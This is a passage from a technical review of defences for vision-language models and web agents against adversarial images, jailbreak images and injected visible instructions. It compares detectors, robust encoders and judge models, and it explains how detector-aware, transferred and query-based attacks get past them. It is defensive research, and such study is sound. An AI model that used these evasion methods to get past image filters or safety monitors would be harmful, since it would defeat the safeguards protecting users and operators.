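Musso and colleagues found more transfer from other encoders to CLIP than Eddoubi and colleagues did. One likely reason is that Swin and DINOv2 are large general-purpose encoders like CLIP, while the conventional networks tested by Eddoubi and colleagues had been trained to find low-level traces of image generators. The two tests also used different measures, and a modest shift in scores can move many images across a threshold while leaving most of the ranking intact.

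An attacker may not need to guess the encoder correctly, because CLIP has only a few popular versions and an attack can target several encoders at once. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) looks for perturbations built on CLIP that carry over to other images, domains, models and tasks at the same time.

Older experiments support the same conclusion. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a detector on separate halves of the data and built attacks against one. When the attacker knew the image classifier, 84% of the attacks also evaded the other copy. Allowing 28% more distortion raised this to 98%.

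Secrecy protects a detector better when the attacker gets no feedback. A user with a jailbreak image can upload one version after another and see which ones the filter blocks. Some attacks need only those yes-or-no answers, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend them when a defence is hard to differentiate. But someone who plants an image on a web page may never learn whether a visiting agent's detector flagged it.

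### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can argue that a detector is still useful if evading it makes an attack more visible or less reliable. The size of that effect depends on whether evading the detector conflicts with achieving the attack's original goal.

In the linear approximation, let $u$ be the direction of pixel change that misleads the target model most efficiently, and $v$ the direction that lowers the detector's score most efficiently. Suppose that either constraint alone would take a perturbation of length 1. Satisfying both then takes a length of

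$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \cos(u, v)}}.$$

If the direction that misleads the target and the direction that lowers the detector's score are unrelated, their cosine is about 0 and the perturbation has to be 41% longer. At a cosine of −0.8, where misleading the target strongly raises the detector's score, it has to be 3.2 times as long, and at −0.95 it has to be 6.3 times as long. A detector is therefore hard to evade only if it measures something the attack needs, and a head that has learned an incidental trace of PGD makes the attack only a little harder.

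Carlini and Wagner measured how much more an attacker must alter an image to evade each of several detectors. The table gives the average distance between the original and altered images, with and without the detector. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Detector | Images | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
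| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Small network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 400% |

The dropout detector switches off random parts of the classifier on each run and flags images whose classification keeps changing. It was the hardest of the ten detectors to defeat. It still caught 60% of images from the first attack designed against it, but an attack with a redesigned objective succeeded 98% of the time. The changes that got past the dropout and kernel density detectors were large enough for people to begin to notice on MNIST, but remained invisible on CIFAR-10 even at five times the usual size.

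The attacks on detectors of generated images also differed in how much they damaged the picture. Researchers often measure this with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. With a cap of 8/255, Musso and colleagues' attack on a single encoder kept the index at 0.989. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors together, and the index was 0.85 at the same cap. At 16/255 it was 0.63, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different images, but it suggests that an attacker who has to cover many possible detectors damages the image more. Lossy compression could have weakened the attacks, but Eddoubi and colleagues saved their images without it.

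Loss of image quality only deters attackers who need to stay hidden. A grainy patch in a perturbed photograph on social media might make somebody suspicious, but quality matters much less for a user submitting a jailbreak image, or on a web page that only an agent is likely to visit. Attackers who use visible instructions avoid much of the conflict between misleading the target model and evading the detector, because the words mislead the model and any perturbation only has to lower the detector's score.

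A detector may hinder attacks on agents mainly by making them less reliable. Malicious Image Patches are already brittle, and a patch designed to evade the detector would also have to keep its score low on every screen layout. But this makes the attack harder only if the detector would have caught a patch that wasn't designed to evade it, and the simple detector in *WAInjectBench* probably would not have.

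## Can the encoder or the classifier be made harder to fool?

Adversarial training of the encoder makes a harmful-image filter much harder to fool, but it removes much of the signal that a perturbation detector needs. The other defenses help much less once the attacker takes them into account.

### Training the encoder on attacks

Adversarial training generates attacks on the encoder throughout its training and adjusts the weights to resist them. The developer then freezes the encoder and fits a classifier to its embeddings as usual.

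TeCoA, a method from 2023, does this to CLIP with labelled photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph $x$ of class $y$, it looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to CLIP's classification, then changes the encoder to reduce that damage. The loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}},$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption for class $k$. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The captions cover only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so the lengths can change arbitrarily, which harms models such as LLaVA that use vectors that are not normalised.

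Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new encoder $f$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2.$$

This training keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original model's embedding of the clean image. Because it also allows no perturbation ($\delta = 0$), clean images keep nearly the same embeddings, so LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining. The training takes two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

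In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, with an attacker who had all the weights. With ordinary CLIP, perturbations of up to 4/255 cut the average score from 76.2 to 1.0. With TeCoA, LLaVA averaged 55.2 on clean images and 24.0 on attacked ones, and with FARE it averaged 65.0 and 26.3. With FARE, LLaVA also responded to the perturbed street photograph with a caption about a busy street instead of a web link.

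Stronger attacks have since exposed the limits of FARE, and better encoders have appeared. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several encoders in LLaVA. The table gives average scores under a combination of attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

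| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked | Questions about text in the image: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% |

AdvXLCLIP-L's original training, on a very large collection of captioned web images, included adversarial attacks, rather than adding them in a short fine-tuning at the end. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limited robustness to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's original ones. Dropping that requirement meant retraining LLaVA to work with the new encoder. A detector would only need its classifier head retrained, which takes little work.

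Later fine-tuning methods have made smaller gains than FARE did. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports beating FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions, at 8/255. Even tiny perturbations still lower classification accuracy. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the fine-tuned ViT-B/16's average accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 56.1% on clean images to 35.1% after an attack limited to 1/255. Work on such methods continues, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a new one with seven others, including TeCoA and FARE.

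### Which detectors gain from a robust encoder

Adversarial training trains the encoder to reduce how much a perturbation changes the embedding, but a perturbation detector relies on that change. Malik and colleagues compared the image vectors that LLaVA's language model receives for clean and attacked pictures. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 in the most robust version of the model. For vectors of length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so these similarities correspond to distances of 0.97 and about 0.32.

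If the pooled vector behaves the same way, the shift that Krakover and colleagues use to detect attacks is only a third as large. Larger weights in the head would not restore the signal, because they would also magnify the ordinary differences between images. If FARE's loss reached zero, a clean image and its perturbed copy would have identical embeddings, and no head could tell them apart.

An operator who controls both models can avoid the conflict by using the robust encoder in the target model and ordinary CLIP in the detector. The detector is as easy to evade as before, but the attacker also has to fool a more robust target model.

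Adversarial training should weaken the signal from visible instructions less than the signal from perturbations, since visible instructions change the picture far more. But the last column of the table shows that LLaVA with FARE lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on questions about text in images, so a detector built on the same encoder may have more trouble with the words in a pop-up. LLaVA lost much less accuracy with AdvXLCLIP-L.

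Filters for harmful pictures benefit the most, because a small perturbation does not change what a picture shows. Croce and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour test, which compares a picture with 1,500 labelled ones, using encoders trained with TeCoA and FARE. The training capped perturbations at 4/255, half the cap for the attacks in the test. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly.

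| Encoder | Pornographic: clean | Pornographic: attacked | Neutral: clean | Neutral: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 69.2% | 35.0% |

FARE costs almost nothing on clean pictures here. The attacked figures would probably be lower, however, against somebody who also had the labelled pictures.

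Croce and colleagues also used a robust encoder to repeat the experiment that had turned a grey image into noise with the same CLIP embedding as a photograph. This time, the optimised image looked like the photograph. An attacker who wants a harmless embedding may therefore have to make the picture look harmless, which defeats the purpose of posting it.

A robust encoder can improve an existing filter without replacing it. Croce and colleagues flagged a picture if either LAION's detector or the FARE detector flagged it, which caught 91.0% of attacked unsafe pictures, compared with 28.2% for LAION's detector alone. The false positive rate on clean pictures rose from 1.8% to 10.4%, which is tolerable for cleaning a dataset but not for blocking people's uploads.

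The same training has also helped detectors of AI-generated images. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) applied FARE's loss to the encoder of one such detector and reports that it then performed almost as well on clean images and much better on attacked ones.

### Training the head on attacks

Keeping CLIP frozen and training only the classifier on images altered to evade the detector would take less compute than retraining CLIP. At each step, the software perturbs the malicious training images to lower their scores, then trains the classifier on the perturbed versions.

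With $g = J^\top w$ as before, the head trains on the worst-case logit

$$w \cdot z + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

The last term, the most that a perturbation can lower the logit, penalises directions in the embedding that are sensitive to pixel changes. Suppose one direction puts malicious images 3 points above the threshold, but a perturbation can lower their logit by 5. Another puts them only 1 point above, but a perturbation can lower their logit by only 0.4. Ordinary training favours the first direction, while detector-aware training favours the second. If every useful direction is like the first, no choice of weights will help, because doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the possible drop.

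Evidence from LLaVA suggests that ordinary CLIP has this problem. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images while it used ordinary CLIP. LLaVA's average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was still zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions. A detector's head might do better than LLaVA did with ordinary CLIP, because choosing between two labels is easier than writing a caption. But a small head seems unlikely to compensate for the encoder when LLaVA's much larger language model could not.

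### Checks at run time

Other defences add a step that runs on each new image. One of the simplest is to add random noise before encoding. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the similarity between the vectors of attacked images and those of the clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71. LLaVA's scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images.

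An attacker who expects noise can optimise the perturbation over many noisy copies $x' + \eta_i$ at once, minimising the average

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x' + \eta_i),$$

where $L$ measures how far the attack is from success. Noise still helped against this attack. Malik and colleagues nevertheless say that the protection does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know how the operator processes images.

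A detector that compares an image's embedding with those of altered copies has a similar weakness. If a perturbation works equally well on every copy, the attacked image's embedding stays as stable as a clean image's. Some existing perturbations have this property. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), the stability scores of attacked and clean images overlapped heavily under all six alterations tested.

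*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Shield, a defence that runs an image classifier and CLIP on the same picture and rejects it if they choose different classes. The classifier may or may not have adversarial training. Every attack in the table could change colour values by up to 8/255. The "attacked" columns count an image as a success if the system classifies it correctly or rejects it.

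| Dataset and classifier | Clean: alone | Clean: with Multi-Shield | Attacked: alone | Attacked: with Multi-Shield | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.7% | 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, robust | 75.1% | 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
| Food-101, ordinary ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 77.3% | 0% | 97.7% | 74.4% |
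| Food-101, ordinary ViT-B/16 | 86.2% | 83.4% | 0% | 98.6% | 27.9% |

A detector-aware attack removes nearly all of Multi-Shield's improvement for the robust classifiers. On ImageNet, Multi-Shield raises accuracy under that attack by 5.5 percentage points but lowers it on clean images by 8 points.

The 74.4% for ResNet-50 on Food-101 is probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence. Villani and colleagues report that an attack on CLIP alone succeeds every time, as does an attack on this classifier alone, so the hard part is fooling both with one perturbation. Fooling both was much easier with ViT-B/16, perhaps because CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer. A better optimiser might close the gap between the two models. Still, two older detectors built on a classifier's internal features did worse. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, detector-aware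 attacks reduced both to 0%, one of them from 96.1%.

Multi-Shield also needs a list of possible classes, which a web agent's screenshots do not have. An operator could apply the same idea by running two detectors on different encoders, but this would raise more false alarms.

*Backdoor as Probe* uses a single model, the edited CLIP described earlier. A backdoor is normally a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, but Wang and colleagues plant one to help the defender, so that typical attacks produce a strong signal. If the signal exceeds 1.93, the software tries to repair the image by adding a small perturbation. Two steps move the image's embedding away from its current position, and a third moves it towards the region where clean images lie.

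Across 16 datasets, with attacks limited to 1/255, the edited CLIP's average accuracy on attacked images rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Processing takes 3.75 milliseconds for an image that isn't flagged as attacked and about 57 milliseconds for one that needs repair. Most of the improvement came from the push away from the current position. Without it, accuracy on attacked images was only 22.3%.

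Wang and colleagues tested a detector-aware attack on ImageNet. The attack optimised for a wrong classification, with a penalty whenever the signal exceeded the threshold. They tried three penalties, with ten optimisation steps each. The most effective penalty reduced accuracy on attacked images from 39.6% to 27.2%. With a penalty ten times as large, accuracy was 34.7%, because the optimisation focused less on causing a wrong classification. An attacker who picked the best penalty for every image would do at least as well, and probably better. The signal is a weighted sum of activations, so an attacker can lower it in the same way as a linear head's logit.

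The method has so far helped vision-language models only a little. It was tested on captions from LLaVA, scored on a scale where the undefended model gets 100 on clean images. With transferred perturbations of up to 16/255, the method raised scores from 21.1 to 24.6 for one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for another.

### What a guarantee covers

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed, but a certified method comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the output.

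Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for any classifier, including an embedding detector. The software makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function used earlier. In practice the software estimates a safe lower limit for $p$ from the copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

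The guaranteed radius is small for images of CLIP's size. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$ give a radius of 0.58, which allows a change of only 0.4/255 in each of the 150,528 values if it is spread evenly. Covering a change of 4/255 in every value would require a radius of 6.1. At the same $p$, the noise would then need a standard deviation 2.6 times the full range from black to white, and no encoder could recognise anything in such a picture. Smoothing is also slow, since 1,000 copies at 6 milliseconds each take six seconds.

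Certification has a more basic problem when used for a detector of perturbations. It guarantees that nearby images get the same label, and the clean original is near the attacked image. If the detector certifies an attacked image as malicious with a radius larger than the perturbation, it must also flag the clean original. Certification suits a filter for harmful pictures much better, because the original and the perturbed copy should get the same label.

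LipSim, in the last row of Croce and colleagues' table, uses a different kind of certificate. Its design ensures that its output never moves further than its input does, in Euclidean distance. The proof covers small changes and comes with a large loss of accuracy. LipSim recognised 65.8% of clean pornographic pictures, and FARE, which has no proof, did better both with and without an attack.

### Why large gains should arouse suspicion

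Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is not much easier than classifying the attacked image correctly.

The theorem concerns a classifier that may also reject an image. Call it robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered copy within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects the copy. From such a system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, it works as follows:

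1. If the system accepts $\hat x$, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within the search radius and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct. The construction resembles error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

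The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no further training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data has held back robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power has. If he is right, an extraordinary result for a detector is as surprising as an extraordinary result for a classifier at half the distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. One implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attacks designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

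The same check works on newer detectors. Multi-Shield with the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 92.7% on clean images and 91.8% on attacked ones, so it handled both the clean and attacked versions correctly for at least 84.5% of images. If that held against every attack up to 8/255, it would imply a classifier with 84.5% accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had about 79%. As expected, the detector-aware attack lowered the score on attacked images to 20.4%.

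Wan and Yang's detector missed one PGD attack in 3,066 at a perturbation size of 3/255. If no attack could evade it more often, some classifier would withstand perturbations of 1.5/255 on more than 99.9% of the images that CLIP classifies correctly. The model in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* withstands smaller perturbations, of 1/255, on only about 63% of the images it classifies correctly. The two tests used different images and models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attack designed to fool the detector as well as CLIP would evade detection far more often.

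The theorem still allows a detector to cover twice the distance that a classifier does, and certified methods come close to this. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that catches attackers who don't know about it.

The theorem also does not apply to pop-ups or to patches that can appear anywhere in a picture. Its proof makes two small changes in a row and relies on their sum being within the limit, but two patches in different corners do not add up to one patch. The theorem therefore does not rule out a strong detector for these attacks, though it gives no reason to expect one.

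## When are other detectors better, and what is this one good for?

Detectors that use the target model's internal activity do better than an embedding detector on jailbreaks, and large vision-language models do better on visible instructions. These are the attacks that matter most for chatbots and agents. An embedding detector is faster and needs no access to the target model, so it is useful for sorting large numbers of images, but it is a poor choice as the only protection for an agent that can do damage.

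### Reading the target model's own activity

A vision-language model processes the image and the user's text together, layer by layer, before it writes the first word of its answer. A detector can read the vectors inside the model at that point. This adds little computation, because the model computes those vectors anyway.

NearSide does this with a single direction. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, collected questions that a model answered harmlessly with a clean photograph and harmfully with a perturbed copy. They did this for LLaVA and for MiniGPT-4, another open model, with 500 training pairs each. If $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the last layer's vectors for the attacked and clean versions of pair $i$, the direction is the average difference:

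$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - c_i).$$

NearSide flags an input with vector $z$ if $z \cdot D/\|D\|$ exceeds a threshold halfway between that quantity's averages for clean and attacked inputs. It is a linear head whose weights are computed by subtraction instead of by an optimiser.

Averaged over three test sets, NearSide classified 83.1% of inputs to LLaVA and 93.5% of inputs to MiniGPT-4 correctly. On the hardest set for LLaVA, it caught only 43% of attacks, with an FPR of about 1%. A lower threshold would have caught 87.6% at an FPR of about 7%, so the scores separated attacks from harmless inputs fairly well, but the threshold from training was too strict. Huang and colleagues also transferred the direction from one model to the other, using a linear map fitted to harmless inputs. Accuracy fell to 69.5% on LLaVA and 85.1% on MiniGPT-4.

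HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, convert each layer's vector into a list $h_l$ with one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They compare it with a list $r$ that has a 1 for each of about 20 tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and a 0 for all others:

$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}.$$

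The detector adds up $F_l$ over the layers where a few safe and unsafe examples differ most, which are layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA. Using only these layers instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.830 on jailbreaks that present a harmful request as a picture of text.

Jiang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.922 on LLaVA, but other researchers got worse results with the same detector. On FigStep, a dataset of images containing text, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.846 and Hua and colleagues measured 0.577. Both groups took their benign examples from versions of the MM-Vet dataset.

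In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace the list of refusal words with trained classifiers. They fit a linear classifier to each layer, using 100 pairs of safe and unsafe questions and no jailbreaks. Each classifier estimates how likely the input is to be unsafe. An autoencoder then learns the usual pattern of these estimates from 320 safe inputs, and the detector flags inputs whose estimates the autoencoder reconstructs badly. On LLaVA, this caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from five attack methods at a false positive rate of 1%.

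That FPR applies only to harmless questions from SEED-Bench. For practical use, Liang and colleagues set LLaVA's threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.075, which 10% of a separate set of harmless questions exceeded. But harmless questions from MM-Vet v2 had an average error of 0.107 and a maximum of 0.747. For the average to be that high, at least 4.8% of them must have exceeded the threshold, and the true share is probably much larger.

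### Distinguishing the harmful from the unfamiliar

In a paper presented at ACL 2026, Hua and colleagues mainly set out to solve the problem of false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. They had already shown that JailDAM, which is trained only on benign examples, often flags harmless inputs from new sources. In their test, harmless questions about medical scans got almost the same range of scores as jailbreaks.

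Their method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, compares each input with known attacks as well as with benign examples. It takes the vector for the final input token from a middle layer of the target model, and a small network compresses this vector from about 4,096 numbers to 256. The training of that network pushes benign and malicious examples apart. One version of the method then computes

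$$s(z) = \min_{b} D_M(z, b) - \min_{m} D_M(z, m),$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, $b$ ranges over the benign datasets and $m$ over the malicious ones. Suppose an unfamiliar medical question is 9 units from the nearest benign dataset and 12 from the nearest malicious one. Its score is −3, so it passes, although a detector that only measured the distance from benign data might flag it. A jailbreak at distances of 9 and 4 scores 5. The other version replaces the Mahalanobis distances with the distances to the 50th-nearest benign and malicious examples.

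To choose the layer, Hua and colleagues used pairs of questions with nearly the same wording, such as how to "snipe" a bargain on a shopping site and how to "snipe" a person there. Middle layers separated the harmless question from the harmful one most clearly.

On the harder benchmark described earlier, the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA caught 94.1% of attacks at an FPR of 10.1%, compared with JailDAM's FPR of 27.1%. Across three target models and both versions of the method, the average FPR ranged from 10% to 25%, which is still far too high for everyday use. The FPR also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of six percentage points across 20 retrainings of the best version.

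Hua and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold could bring the FPR below 1%, but they don't report how many attacks the detector would then catch. Their best AUROC was 0.986. If the scores of malicious and benign images follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a TPR of about 78% at an FPR of 1%.

The detector adds about 0.03 seconds to one pass through LLaVA, an increase of 4% to 5.5%. With no training examples of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, it failed on them, but it improved sharply after training on five to ten.

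### Does CLIP lack the safety signal?

Hua and colleagues argue that the strongest safety signals are in the target model's own representations rather than in general-purpose embeddings such as CLIP's. Their results support a weaker claim, that the target model's representations are better for detecting jailbreaks.

The fairest comparison applies the same formula to both kinds of vector. On JailDAM's original test, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.994 with vectors from LLaVA and 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA. Nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.887, respectively. LLaVA's vectors gave better results both times, but FLAVA's embeddings clearly contained much of the information needed for detection.

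The comparison on the harder benchmark changes both the detector's formula and its input vectors. Hua and colleagues take the logistic regression's AUROC of 0.617 on FLAVA embeddings as proof that a detector needs the target model's internal activity. But their two-autoencoder variant of JailDAM reached 0.915 using CLIP embeddings. Much of the logistic regression's failure must therefore come from the classifier, the training data or FLAVA itself.

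More than half of that benchmark's test inputs contain only text (550 of the 1,000 benign inputs and 550 of the 900 malicious ones). The results therefore mainly show that LLaVA's language model is better at recognizing harmful requests than a general encoder is. They give little information about which vectors are best for detecting a perturbed image.

The target model has one clear advantage over any detector that scores the image alone. It combines the image with the text before the detector uses the model's vectors, so it can represent harm that arises only from the two together.

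### Why jailbreak results may not carry over to agents

These four detectors were developed for jailbreaks, where the model is asked for something it was trained to refuse. An instruction to click a button or visit a web page gives the model no reason to refuse, so HiddenDetect and *Learning to Detect* may not flag it.

One example is GradSafe, an older detector that checks the target model's gradients for signs of an unsafe request. When Zhong and colleagues tested it on LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.911 on jailbreak images but 0.652 on images that injected other instructions, such as to change the answer's political slant. The embedding score in their own detector was about equally accurate on both sets. GradSafe's drop is large enough to take seriously, even though the second set had only 25 benign images.

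None of the four papers tests an attack designed to evade its detector. An attacker with the target model's weights already computes gradients through the layers these detectors read, so adding the detector's score to the objective would take little extra work. The near-perfect figures for *Learning to Detect* therefore deserve the same suspicion as those for embedding detectors.

Only the provider of a closed model can read its internal activity, so customers can't use detectors that depend on it. They can use an embedding detector, which checks images before they reach the model and so works with any model.

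### Comparing altered copies

JailGuard relies on attacks being fragile. It makes several altered copies of an image, usually eight, gets the target model's response to each, and flags the image if the responses differ too much. MirrorCheck has the target model describe the image, generates a new image from the description, and compares the embeddings of the two images. If a perturbation has made the model describe a street as something else, the two images should look different.

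Both methods are slow. Liang and colleagues timed three detectors with LLaVA on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre graphics processor. JailGuard took 15.2 seconds per input, MirrorCheck took 2.0 seconds, and their own detector took 0.25 seconds. An embedding detector needs about 0.006 seconds on a similar processor.

Their accuracy also varies widely between tests. The table gives average AUROCs with LLaVA as the target model.

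| Test | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, jailbreaks | 0.755 | 0.762 |
| Liang and colleagues, jailbreaks, benign inputs from SEED-Bench | 0.729 | 0.552 |
| Liang and colleagues, jailbreaks, benign inputs from MM-Vet v2 | 0.481 | 0.546 |
| Zhong and colleagues, jailbreak images | 0.885 | 0.833 |
| Zhong and colleagues, injected instructions | 0.666 | 0.718 |

JailGuard went from moderately useful to no better than guessing when Liang and colleagues changed only the benign inputs. Hua and colleagues examined its errors and found that an attack can succeed on every altered copy of an image, so the responses agree and JailGuard passes the image. Rotating a harmless photograph can also change the correct answer to a question about it, which causes false alarms. All these figures come from developers of competing detectors, who had little reason to tune JailGuard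 or MirrorCheck carefully.

The method described earlier, which measures how an image's embedding changes when the image is altered, uses the same idea but needs much less computation. Its eight extra passes through a small CLIP encoder take about 0.05 seconds.

### Asking a vision-language model to judge

The simplest alternative is to ask a vision-language model whether an image contains a malicious instruction. *WAInjectBench* compared this with other detectors on the web attacks described earlier. The LLaVA judge was only prompted, while the fine-tuned LLaVA was trained on the same 2,000 images as the CLIP detector. The table shows the percentage of images each detector flagged.

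| Detector | VWA-Adv photos | VWA-Adv pages | EIA | Pop-up | WASP | WebInject | VPI | All attacks | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 3.0 | 0 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 0 | 93.8 | 38.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 as judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 9.4 | 8.5 | 30.2 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| JailGuard | 13.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
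| CLIP with logistic regression | 8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Any of the five | 28.9 | 12.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 100 | 12.8 | 95.2 | 49.8 | 13.8 |
| At least three of the five | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

GPT-4o was by far the best single detector. It caught most of the attacks that add visible content to a page, with two false alarms on 948 benign images. But it caught almost none of the faint perturbations. The five detectors together caught 12% to 29% of the images in the three perturbation sets. WebInject's perturbations target a different model, so GPT-4o probably treated the images as ordinary web pages.

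Combining the detectors helped less than the total suggests. The other four caught 18.8% of the attacks that GPT-4o missed, but they also flagged 13.6% of the benign images that it passed. Randomly flagging 13.6% of the images that GPT-4o passed would have done nearly as well. Requiring three detectors to agree removed every false alarm, but also almost every detection.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. They should read small or disguised text better, so GPT-4o's results are probably a low estimate of how well a judge can now detect visible instructions. Specialised judges have also improved, including SafeVision and the guard model that blocked nearly all harmful requests presented as pictures of text. But better reading does not help with a perturbation that contains no words, unless the perturbation also affects the judge.

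An attacker can also reword the instruction. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o to judge the text of a page instead of a screenshot. Its TPR fell from 70% to 36% when the benchmark's developers rewrote forum posts to suggest an action without openly ordering it. A judge that reads screenshots probably has a similar weakness. Because that judge is a vision-language model, an attacker can also target it directly with a perturbation or a misleading sentence.

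The next table compares the families. The accuracy figures come from different attacks and can't be ranked against each other.

| Detector | What it measures | Access to the target model | Example of accuracy | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | Activity in a middle layer | Internal vectors | 94.1% of jailbreaks at 10.1% FPR | 0.03 seconds |
| JailGuard | Differences between responses | Responses to altered copies | 6.8% of web attacks at 4.5% FPR | 15 seconds |
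| GPT-4o as judge | Content of the image | None | 38.1% of web attacks at 0.2% FPR | One call to a large model |
| CLIP with logistic regression | Image embedding | None | 2.9% of web attacks at 0.3% FPR | About 0.006 seconds |

### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks usually contain about as many malicious images as benign ones, or more. Malicious images are rare in ordinary use, so a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false there, even if its error rates stay the same.

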